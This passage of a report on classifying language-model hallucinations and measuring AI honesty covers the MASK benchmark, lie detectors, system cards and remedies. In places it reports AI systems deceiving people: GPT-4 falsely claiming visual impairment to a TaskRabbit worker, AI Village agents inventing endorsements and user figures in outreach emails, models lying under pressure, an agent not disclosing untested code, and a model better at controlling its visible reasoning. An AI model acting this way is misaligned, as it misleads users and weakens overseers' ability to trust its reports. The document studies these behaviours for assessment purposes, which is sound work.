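An assessor could compare these explanations by asking many questions with false assumptions, both with and without permission to reject the question. If ChatGPT answers because it is compelled to do what users ask, permission should remove most of the errors, however the question is worded. If the errors come from a habit of completing familiar questions, they should be more common for familiar types of question than for unusual ones, even with permission. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because permission also changes what text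 is likely to follow. Cappelen and Dever report a test of this kind for a different error. When they changed a river-crossing puzzle so that the boat could hold everything, ChatGPT still gave the standard solution, but it solved the new version when they told it to read carefully.

Even if the compulsion explanation is correct, the Channel answer doesn't express a belief about Dave Yeates. The assertion that someone could walk across was probably a performance error, because ChatGPT had the correct information and the wording of the question seems to have interfered. The name, date and time are better classified as non-beliefs, because there was no record for ChatGPT to have learned. So Cappelen and Dever can still maintain that ChatGPT has beliefs, but they have to accept that this answer doesn't express them.

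**Errors on easy tasks.** We still think someone can add if they get 5,975 instead of 5,985 for 3,477 + 2,508, but we start to doubt it if they say that 1 + 1 = 3. Models sometimes fail at similarly easy tasks. Cappelen and Dever reply that a task that is easy for people may not be easy for a model. People see the inside of a hollow mask as a normal face because human vision developed in a world where most objects bulge outwards. A model's training may likewise give it different normal conditions from ours.

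This reply is plausible but easy to abuse, since a defender could say after any failure that the conditions weren't normal for a model. Cappelen and Dever deny that it can excuse every system. They exclude ELIZA, an early chatbot, because its responses were inflexible and limited to a narrow range of conversations. But they offer no general rule for deciding when a failure counts against an ability. Their replies defeat the argument that hallucinations rule out all belief, but don't settle how to classify any particular hallucination.

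### When answers change between conversations

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of goals and beliefs to the model. This is also a problem for representationalists, because an internal state that doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts may not count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies for further work.

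One charitable interpretation is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote the day before. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday could then come from three agents, each with a different false belief. This interpretation is too permissive, because answers in a new conversation could never be evidence against a belief in an earlier one. Before attributing a belief to one of these agents, an assessor should at least find that the date affects its other answers in the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that the agents wouldn't be fully separate.

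The other reply is that the model has stable beliefs but says something different to serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein say that unstable answers would then be evidence of lying. This could explain a model that praises a business plan to its author and criticises the same plan to an investor. It doesn't explain the birthdays, because nothing suggests that the user wanted a different date each time. An assessor who suspects that a model is saying things it doesn't believe should check whether its answers follow the user's apparent wishes.

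Both replies are meant to defend the idea that the model as a whole has beliefs. For a single hallucination, it is often simpler to say that the model has no belief on that question. Similarly, a person who is sure of their own birthday may give different guesses about a stranger's because they have no belief about it, not because they are lying or are several people.

### How charity can excuse every error

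Charity becomes a problem when an interpreter can use it to excuse any error, as critics said of one defence of human reasoning. In a common reasoning test, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. The correct cards are E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 5. In a version that Stich describes, only five of 128 university students got the right answer.

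Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, argued that such results don't show that people are irrational. He held that the standards of good reasoning rest on ordinary people's intuitions. A theory of people's underlying competence has to predict the same intuitions, so it can't show that competence to be faulty. He concluded that wrong answers must come from performance errors, a lack of education, or researchers applying the wrong standard. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from many critics, including Stich and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

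Stich objects to the claim that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. He finds a similar claim in Dennett's view that only rational systems have beliefs. If Dennett were right, a person who reasoned badly enough would have no beliefs, and so wouldn't be reasoning at all. Stich replies that we can coherently describe someone as having inconsistent beliefs. For example, some people in the card experiments saw a card that broke the rule, agreed that it did, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to look at it.

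The experiments also give Cohen some support. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. Ludwig adds that people may misunderstand what the researcher means by "if" or be inattentive, and that they see their mistake once someone explains it. But people who do well with envelopes may know how to check stamps without understanding the logic in general. People who follow an explanation may also have just learned the logic rather than already known it.

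These doubts apply even more strongly to language models. A model that accepts the correct title of Kalai's dissertation after a user supplies it has shown only that it can use information from the conversation. An assessor who thinks highly of the model can always say that the title is in the weights and nobody has yet found a prompt that retrieves it.

### Keeping the performance-error classification open to refutation

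An assessor can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would count against a performance error. The assessor should name the suspected cause, such as a word limit or a misleading example in the prompt, before testing it. If the model made a performance error, removing the cause should restore the right answer without giving that answer away, while an equally large but irrelevant change should not restore it. The same cause should lead to errors on some other questions that the model normally answers correctly.

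The assessor also needs to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a model is guessing and has a 10% chance of producing the right answer each time. If the assessor tries 20 wordings once each, the chance of at least one right answer is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A single success among 20 wordings is therefore very weak evidence. A better rule is to require at least eight right answers out of ten under one wording. A guessing model would pass with a given wording about four times in ten million, and with at least one of 20 wordings less than once in 100,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that no wording makes the answer easier to guess.

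If the model fails the test, the assessor should drop the performance-error classification for now. Someone may later discover another cause, but they should have to test it the same way.

### Choosing from the results

The table below combines the tests. The assessor asks the neutral question in ten fresh conversations, then tries five rewordings ten times each. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its false answer, measured by a method that works on questions with known answers. No study has established these cut-offs, so an assessor should adjust them to the stakes and settle on them before seeing the results.

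| Same false answer to the neutral question | Right answer under the best rewording | Confidence in the false answer | Other evidence needed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 times | 0 or 1 time | High | The claim affects related answers and tasks, and there is a plausible source for the error | False belief |
| 8 to 10 times | 0 or 1 time | Any | The model gives the same answer about other subjects, or the claim affects nothing else it says | Non-belief (a default or stock phrase) |
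| 0 to 3 times | 0 or 1 time | No higher than the form of the question would justify | A made-up name gets the same kind of answer | Non-belief (a guess) |
| 0 to 2 times | 8 to 10 times | Any | Removing a named cause restores the right answer, and an irrelevant change does not | Performance error |
| Any other combination | | | | Undecided |

Internal signals may help with an undecided case. Four invented cases show how the table works.

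| Case | Same false answer | Right answer, best rewording | Confidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong title for a well-known paper | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.93 | False belief |
| Article that first described a rare moss | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.04 | Non-belief |
| Year of a treaty, entered in a form | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.81 in the form | Performance error |
| Title of a historian's dissertation | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.55 | Undecided |

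The model includes the wrong title for a well-known paper in reading lists and defends it when challenged. The same wrong title appears in about 200 online bibliographies, which gives the error the kind of history Dennett asks for in a false belief. Calling this a performance error would make the model look better informed, but it never gives the right title.

In the moss case, the model cites a different article in each of ten conversations. It cites articles just as readily for a moss that the assessor made up. The detailed citations therefore express no belief about where the description appeared, although the model probably believes that botanists publish such descriptions in journals.

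When filling in a form, the model dates a treaty to 1848 instead of 1846. Other rows in the form contain the year 1848, and the assessor suspects that the model is copying it. When those rows are removed, the model gives the right year in nine of ten attempts, while changing the form's heading makes no difference. The same rows also lead the model to give wrong years for two other treaties that it normally dates correctly. The model is highly confident in its answer on the form, but that doesn't make 1848 a false belief, because it almost always gives the right year elsewhere.

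The case of the historian's dissertation remains undecided. The model gives one wrong title six times, the right title three times and another title once. The best rewording produces the right title only half the time, and the model's answers about the dissertation's subject sometimes fit the right title and sometimes the common wrong one. The model has too much relevant information to be purely guessing, but it can't normally produce the right title and doesn't consistently rely on the wrong one.

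Maximising truth would favour calling this a performance error, because that credits the model with believing the right title. The principle of humanity doesn't settle the classification, since a person who had come across both titles might believe either one or be unsure. More samples would help a little by making the estimated rate more precise. Six repetitions in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true rate, while 60 in 100 would give about 50% to 70%. But even an exact rate of 60% would leave the case undecided, because the model may have two competing associations. The assessor should report the figures and leave the classification open.

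## What the classification changes in an honesty assessment

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) treats truthfulness and honesty as separate standards for AI systems. A count of hallucinations measures only truthfulness, because whether a hallucination is also dishonest depends on whether it is classified as a false belief, a non-belief or a performance error.

A model that states a false belief is like someone who repeats an error from a textbook they trust. We correct the error without accusing the person of dishonesty.

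Hallucinations classified as non-beliefs break a different rule. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers expect each other not to say things they believe to be false or things for which they lack adequate evidence. The model that cited a different article on a rare moss in each conversation broke the rule about evidence but did not contradict any belief it held. Evans and colleagues proposed a standard that covers such cases and does not depend on what the system believes. They called a statement a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this.

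A performance error contradicts what the model holds true. But if a model normally dates a treaty to 1846 and writes 1848 because it copied the year from other rows of a form, there is no sign that it is trying to mislead anyone.

| Kind of statement | Is it true? | Does the model believe it? | Does it contradict a belief? | Is there an intention to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | No | Yes | No | No |
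| Non-belief | No | No | Not about the fact itself | Often unclear |
| Performance error | No | No | Yes | No sign of one |
| Lie | Usually not | No | Yes | Yes |

Some non-beliefs come closer to dishonesty than the table suggests. DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, so each date it gave implied that it knew. An assessor could ask in fresh conversations whether the model knows the birthday. If it reliably answers no but still supplies a date whenever someone asks for one, the date misrepresents what the model knows. A habit of guessing, learned from tests that reward it, could still explain this without any intention to mislead.

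### How MASK tests for lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs instead of with the facts. The paper defines lying as stating something that differs from what the model believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. By this definition, if a model wrongly believed the treaty dated from 1848 but said 1846 to please a client, it would be lying even though 1846 is correct.

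Each of the 1,500 test items concerns one claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For most items, the test has four steps:

1. The researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for someone whom the truth would embarrass, and record what it states.
2. They ask the model about the claim three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions.
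3. Another language model reads each reply and records the answer it commits to. A phrase such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the neutral answers. If they differ, the item counts as a lie.

The researchers excluded obvious fiction and prompts that might change a model's beliefs, such as ones claiming that new evidence had appeared. They did the language model's part of the work by hand for a sample of 150 items, and their results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

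If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record it as having no belief about the claim. Nothing it says under pressure then counts as a lie, but the item stays in the total. The honesty score is the share of all items on which the model did not lie, so it includes evasions and non-beliefs as well as honest statements. Scale Labs acknowledges on its public ranking page, *MASK*, that unclear beliefs raise a model's score.

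The effect can be large. The table uses Ren and colleagues' published results for four models. The last column excludes items where the model evaded the question or had no belief.

| Model | Stated its belief | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
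| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |

The tiny Llama model gets the best honesty score of the four, but it lied in about half of the cases where the comparison was possible. The last column is too harsh on models that know the truth and decline to comment, because they have not lied. Ren and colleagues therefore ran a version of the analysis that removes only the items on which a model has no belief. In their main results, models trained with more computation were more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Removing the non-beliefs weakened the link between computation and dishonesty but did not eliminate it, so part of the small models' apparent honesty came from having no settled view to contradict.

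Several newer models score much higher. Scale Labs gives 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning, compared with 61.6% for OpenAI's o1-Pro and 44.5% for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's 2026 reports, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures may come from different runs of the test, so small differences between them mean little. According to Scale Labs, models evade or lack a belief on roughly 25% to 35% of items. A score of 95% could therefore mean that a model stated its belief on 65% of items, lied on 5%, and evaded or lacked a belief on the other 30%.

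Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for them reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

MASK doesn't measure intent, although its definition of a lie requires it. Ren and colleagues wrote situations that give the model a motive to lie, but did not check for that motive in each answer. This is reasonable when a model writes a misleading press statement for an employer, because the situation explains why it would say something false. It would be much less reasonable for ordinary hallucinations, where the prompt often gives the model no reason to mislead anyone.

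### Lie detectors and the word "lie"

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to train models to recognise their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, and took the examples of factual lies from MASK. They say that something has gone wrong when a model gives one answer to a neutral question, gives the opposite answer under pressure and stands by the second answer when challenged, whether we call this lying or inconsistency.

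That position makes sense for anyone who mainly wants to catch contradictions. If a company's chatbot gives customers a false account of a product recall, the company needs to know, whatever the cause. But it also has to choose a remedy, and the right one depends on the cause. The company can't infer the cause from the chatbot standing by its answer, since the experiments on snowballing found that models also defend false claims just because they have already made them.

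The labels were hard to settle. When the researchers had GPT-5 review them with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. Under GPT-5's instructions, honest mistakes and unsupported claims that no evidence contradicts did not count as lying, but inventing facts did. The article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" could be labeled either way under those rules, and so could a steady false belief, which conflicts with the correct answer but is an honest mistake.

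The trained detectors worked well only on familiar kinds of lies. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data. On other kinds, the AUC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. A much larger Qwen model reached 0.98 to 0.99 without this training when simply asked about the lies.

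Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failure, and each would change how an assessor classifies the supposed lies:

- **The model may not know why it answered as it did.** In one setting, examples taught models that a star marks the correct option, and the researchers then put the star beside a wrong one. The models often chose it and justified the choice from the subject matter without mentioning the star. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the real cause, the explanation is a non-belief about the model's own reasoning.
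- A model may also switch to the user's opinion as a reflex, without any plan to mislead. If it normally gives the right answer, the switch resembles a performance error.
- **The situation may change what the model believes.** In one scenario, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, and a manager wants it to talk about packaging instead. It tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model in such a role may hold different beliefs while it plays the part. If so, the statement is a false belief of the agent in that conversation.

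The explanation that the model's beliefs changed is the easiest to abuse, because it could excuse any lie the model tells while playing a role. It also fits the drug company case poorly, since the prompt gives contamination as the reason for the recall. An assessor could test this explanation by asking the model, in the same conversation, to draft a private note to the factory about what to fix. If the note is about contamination, the model still had the correct information when it blamed the packaging.

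### Telling a lie from a performance error

Whether a model lies or makes a performance error, it gives the right answer when asked neutrally and a wrong one later, so the record is the same. That is why Simhi and colleagues can call errors a model makes despite knowing the answer "dishonest". But the word is normally an accusation, and their trivia errors give little support for one, because nobody gains if a model says that Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox.

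It therefore makes sense to start by asking whether the error serves a goal. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 describes a test in which the model tried to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be visually impaired. The falsehood served the goal of getting the worker's help, so a performance error is a poor explanation for it.

A single useful falsehood may still be a coincidence, so it helps to count errors in both directions. Hopkins and colleagues found that a user's hint sometimes changed a model's answer at random, towards the user's opinion or away from it. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 500 towards the user's opinion and 34 away from it. Counting only the 40 would suggest widespread flattery, although the hint mostly made the model's answers less stable. If the figures were 40 and 4, the model would clearly be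 shifting towards the user's opinion.

An assessor can also change only the incentive. For example, the model could fill in the treaty form once for a client whose claim succeeds only if the treaty dates from after 1847, and again for a client who needs an earlier date. If the model writes 1848 for both clients, and stops doing so only when the assessor removes the other rows with that year, it made a performance error. If it writes 1848 for the first client and 1846 for the second, it is adjusting the date to suit them.

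Trying more than one kind of reminder can help an assessor tell a lie from an error. An instruction to be honest gives a liar a reason to stop, while an instruction to check the other rows addresses a copying error. When Ren and colleagues told two Llama 2 models to answer honestly and truthfully, their honesty scores on MASK rose by 12.2% and 8.8%. But the Llama model that Simhi and colleagues studied gave the Arctic fox answer even after an instruction to be truthful. This is some evidence that the answer wasn't a lie, although a model with a strong enough incentive could ignore the instruction.

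Asking the model afterwards is less informative. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, and its reports matched their results 83.6% of the time. This supports their claim that GPT-4o had the right information. But people who misspeak also correct themselves when someone asks, so an admission that the answer was false doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

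The clearest evidence of dishonesty would be a plan to mislead in the model's written reasoning. The absence of such a plan is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Falsehoods that suit the speaker

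*What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how hard these tests are to apply outside a laboratory. It comes from AI Village, a project that lets AI agents pursue open-ended goals together. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained falsehoods. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

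Many of the falsehoods started when the charity Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had engaged with the message, so it must have reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Later emails described Heifer as having adopted the tool, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that the charity was deploying it globally.

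The same sentence can need a different classification depending on which agent wrote it. An agent that had heard only Sonnet 4.5's version could have a false belief about Heifer from a source it had reason to trust. Opus 4.1 had itself received a rejection, and its memory contained both that rejection and the claim of validation. AI Village suggests that it held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. This might explain "validated", but not "deploying globally", which appeared in neither record. That phrase is either a lie or a non-belief that made the email more persuasive.

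AI Village ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and never found one that stated an intention to lie and then lied. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers for a puzzle game, the only purpose stated in its reasoning was to show the game's relevance. Real figures would have served that purpose too, so it falls short of a plan to deceive.

It seems more damning that the inventions made the agents' work look better. However, promotional emails usually contain endorsements and impressive numbers, so a model imitating them would produce the same pattern without intending to mislead. Researchers could test these explanations by having the agents email people who want only untested tools. An agent pursuing its goal should then stop claiming that charities use its tool, while an agent copying the style of promotional emails would probably continue.

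An invention can also turn into a false belief. OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder details, such as an account name, when it lacked real ones. When the software then compressed o3's memory, the note that the details were fake could be lost. After that, o3 treated the invented name as real, and repeating it was an honest mistake. An assessor who reads only the later message would miss that o3 had made the name up.

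### One sample and several dishonesty rates

Suppose an assessor has classified 200 answers from one model. 100 are correct and express true beliefs, 50 express steady false beliefs, and 30 are non-beliefs. In the other 20, the model had the right answer but gave a wrong one, and the assessor found no sign that it did so intentionally. The dishonesty rate depends on which of these answers the assessor counts as dishonest.

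| What counts as dishonest | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only intended lies | 0 ÷ 200 | 0% |
| Every answer that contradicts a belief | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| Every answer that contradicts a belief, with non-beliefs left out of the total | 20 ÷ 170 | 11.8% |
| Contradictions and non-beliefs | 50 ÷ 200 | 25% |
| Every false answer | 100 ÷ 200 | 50% |

The model is truthful half the time under every rule. MASK's main score follows the rule that gives 10%, and the version that excludes items on which the model has no belief follows the rule that gives 11.8%. Only the 50% figure is plainly wrong, because it counts the 50 sincere errors as dishonest.

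The other rates measure different things. The model lied in 0% of its answers. In 10% it went against its beliefs, and in 25% a listener could not take the answer as the model's view. A report that gives one rate should also give the four counts, so that readers can calculate the others.

The counts depend on how carefully the assessor examined the correct answers. If ten of them were lucky guesses, there are 40 non-beliefs instead of 30. The 11.8% figure becomes 20 ÷ 160, or 12.5%, and the 25% figure becomes 60 ÷ 200, or 30%.

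A model's rate can also improve when the model gets worse. Suppose a new version no longer gives consistent neutral answers on ten of the 20 questions where the old version contradicted itself. Those ten become non-beliefs, so the 10% rate falls to 5% although the model still gives the same wrong answers, while the 25% rate doesn't change. Comparing versions of a model therefore requires checking whether the number of non-beliefs has changed.

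### What the developers' own reports separate

Developers publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and risks, and the categories in them have shifted. The "Honesty" chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model answers accurately without hallucinating, which in the terms used here is mostly truthfulness. A separate alignment assessment covers cases in which the model misrepresented the results of its tools.

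Two months later, Anthropic grouped MASK with several kinds of hallucination under "Honesty and hallucinations" in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, that card defines truthfulness as asserting only what one believes to be true, which is the definition of honesty in this report. A reader comparing cards has to check what each test measures rather than rely on its name.

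The September card keeps the combined heading but covers factual hallucinations and MASK separately, and it examines misleading behaviour towards users in another part of the card. This separation is useful because a single honesty score would hide differences in the results. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.1 was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure. On factual questions without web search, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers as well as more incorrect ones. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, separates self-serving bias from honesty.

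OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, separated "intentional hallucinations" from other hallucinations. OpenAI used another model to read o1's reasoning and flag cases where the reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. Many of these were invented references. The category fits cases in which a model knows that it has no reference and supplies one anyway, but identifying them this way depends on the written reasoning being a faithful record of the model's thinking.

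None of these categories separates false beliefs from non-beliefs. A test of factual hallucinations usually counts both a learned misconception and a wild guess as wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in one test of factual recall but 15th for how rarely it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. The ranking shows that Fable 5 answers too readily, but an engineer would have to ask the questions again to find out which errors were guesses.

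Failure to disclose needs its own category. Suppose an agent cannot run the tests for a program and hands over the code without saying so. The agent has stated nothing false, so a hallucination test finds no error, and MASK excludes omissions by design. Yet the user will probably assume that the tests passed. To judge the agent's honesty, an assessor has to find out whether the agent had registered that the tests never ran and whether the user could reasonably expect to be told.

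### Choosing a remedy

The classification also determines which remedies are worth trying first.

| Finding | Remedy to try first | Remedy likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Correct the training data, or give the model a reliable source | An instruction to be honest |
| Non-belief | Reward admitting ignorance, and penalise confident wrong answers | Rewording the question |
| Performance error | Remove the cause, or let the model reason and check its answer | More training text about the same fact |
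| Lie | Remove the incentive, and train the model to be honest under pressure | More factual knowledge |

Correcting a model's false beliefs by rewarding approved answers risks teaching it to say what its developers would approve instead of what it believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly check its answers about sunshine. One possible AI reports its own best guess, and another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' feedback is always correct during training, both receive the same reward.

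Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even when training succeeds. They don't show that such training usually fails. For instance, if the people rating a model's answers believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, a model that has learned to satisfy them might repeat the myth despite having better information. Neutral questioning would then make the answer look like a false belief, because the model would repeat it every time.

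For non-beliefs, it is hard to decide how often a model should decline to answer. A model that declines more often gives fewer wrong answers, but it also withholds some correct ones, as the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests. The right balance depends on the use. A lawyer who needs real cases loses little when a model declines to name one, but someone brainstorming might prefer a clearly labeled guess.

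Remedies for lying have only partly worked. Besides instructing models to be honest, Ren and colleagues trained small additions to the two Llama 2 models that pushed their internal states towards those produced by honest prompts. These additions raised the models' honesty scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, but both models still lied on some items.

When the classification is undecided, the safest remedy is to check the answer against an outside source. A program that looks up every reference before the user sees it will catch the nonexistent Smith and Doe article whether the model believed in it, made it up or was trying to impress.
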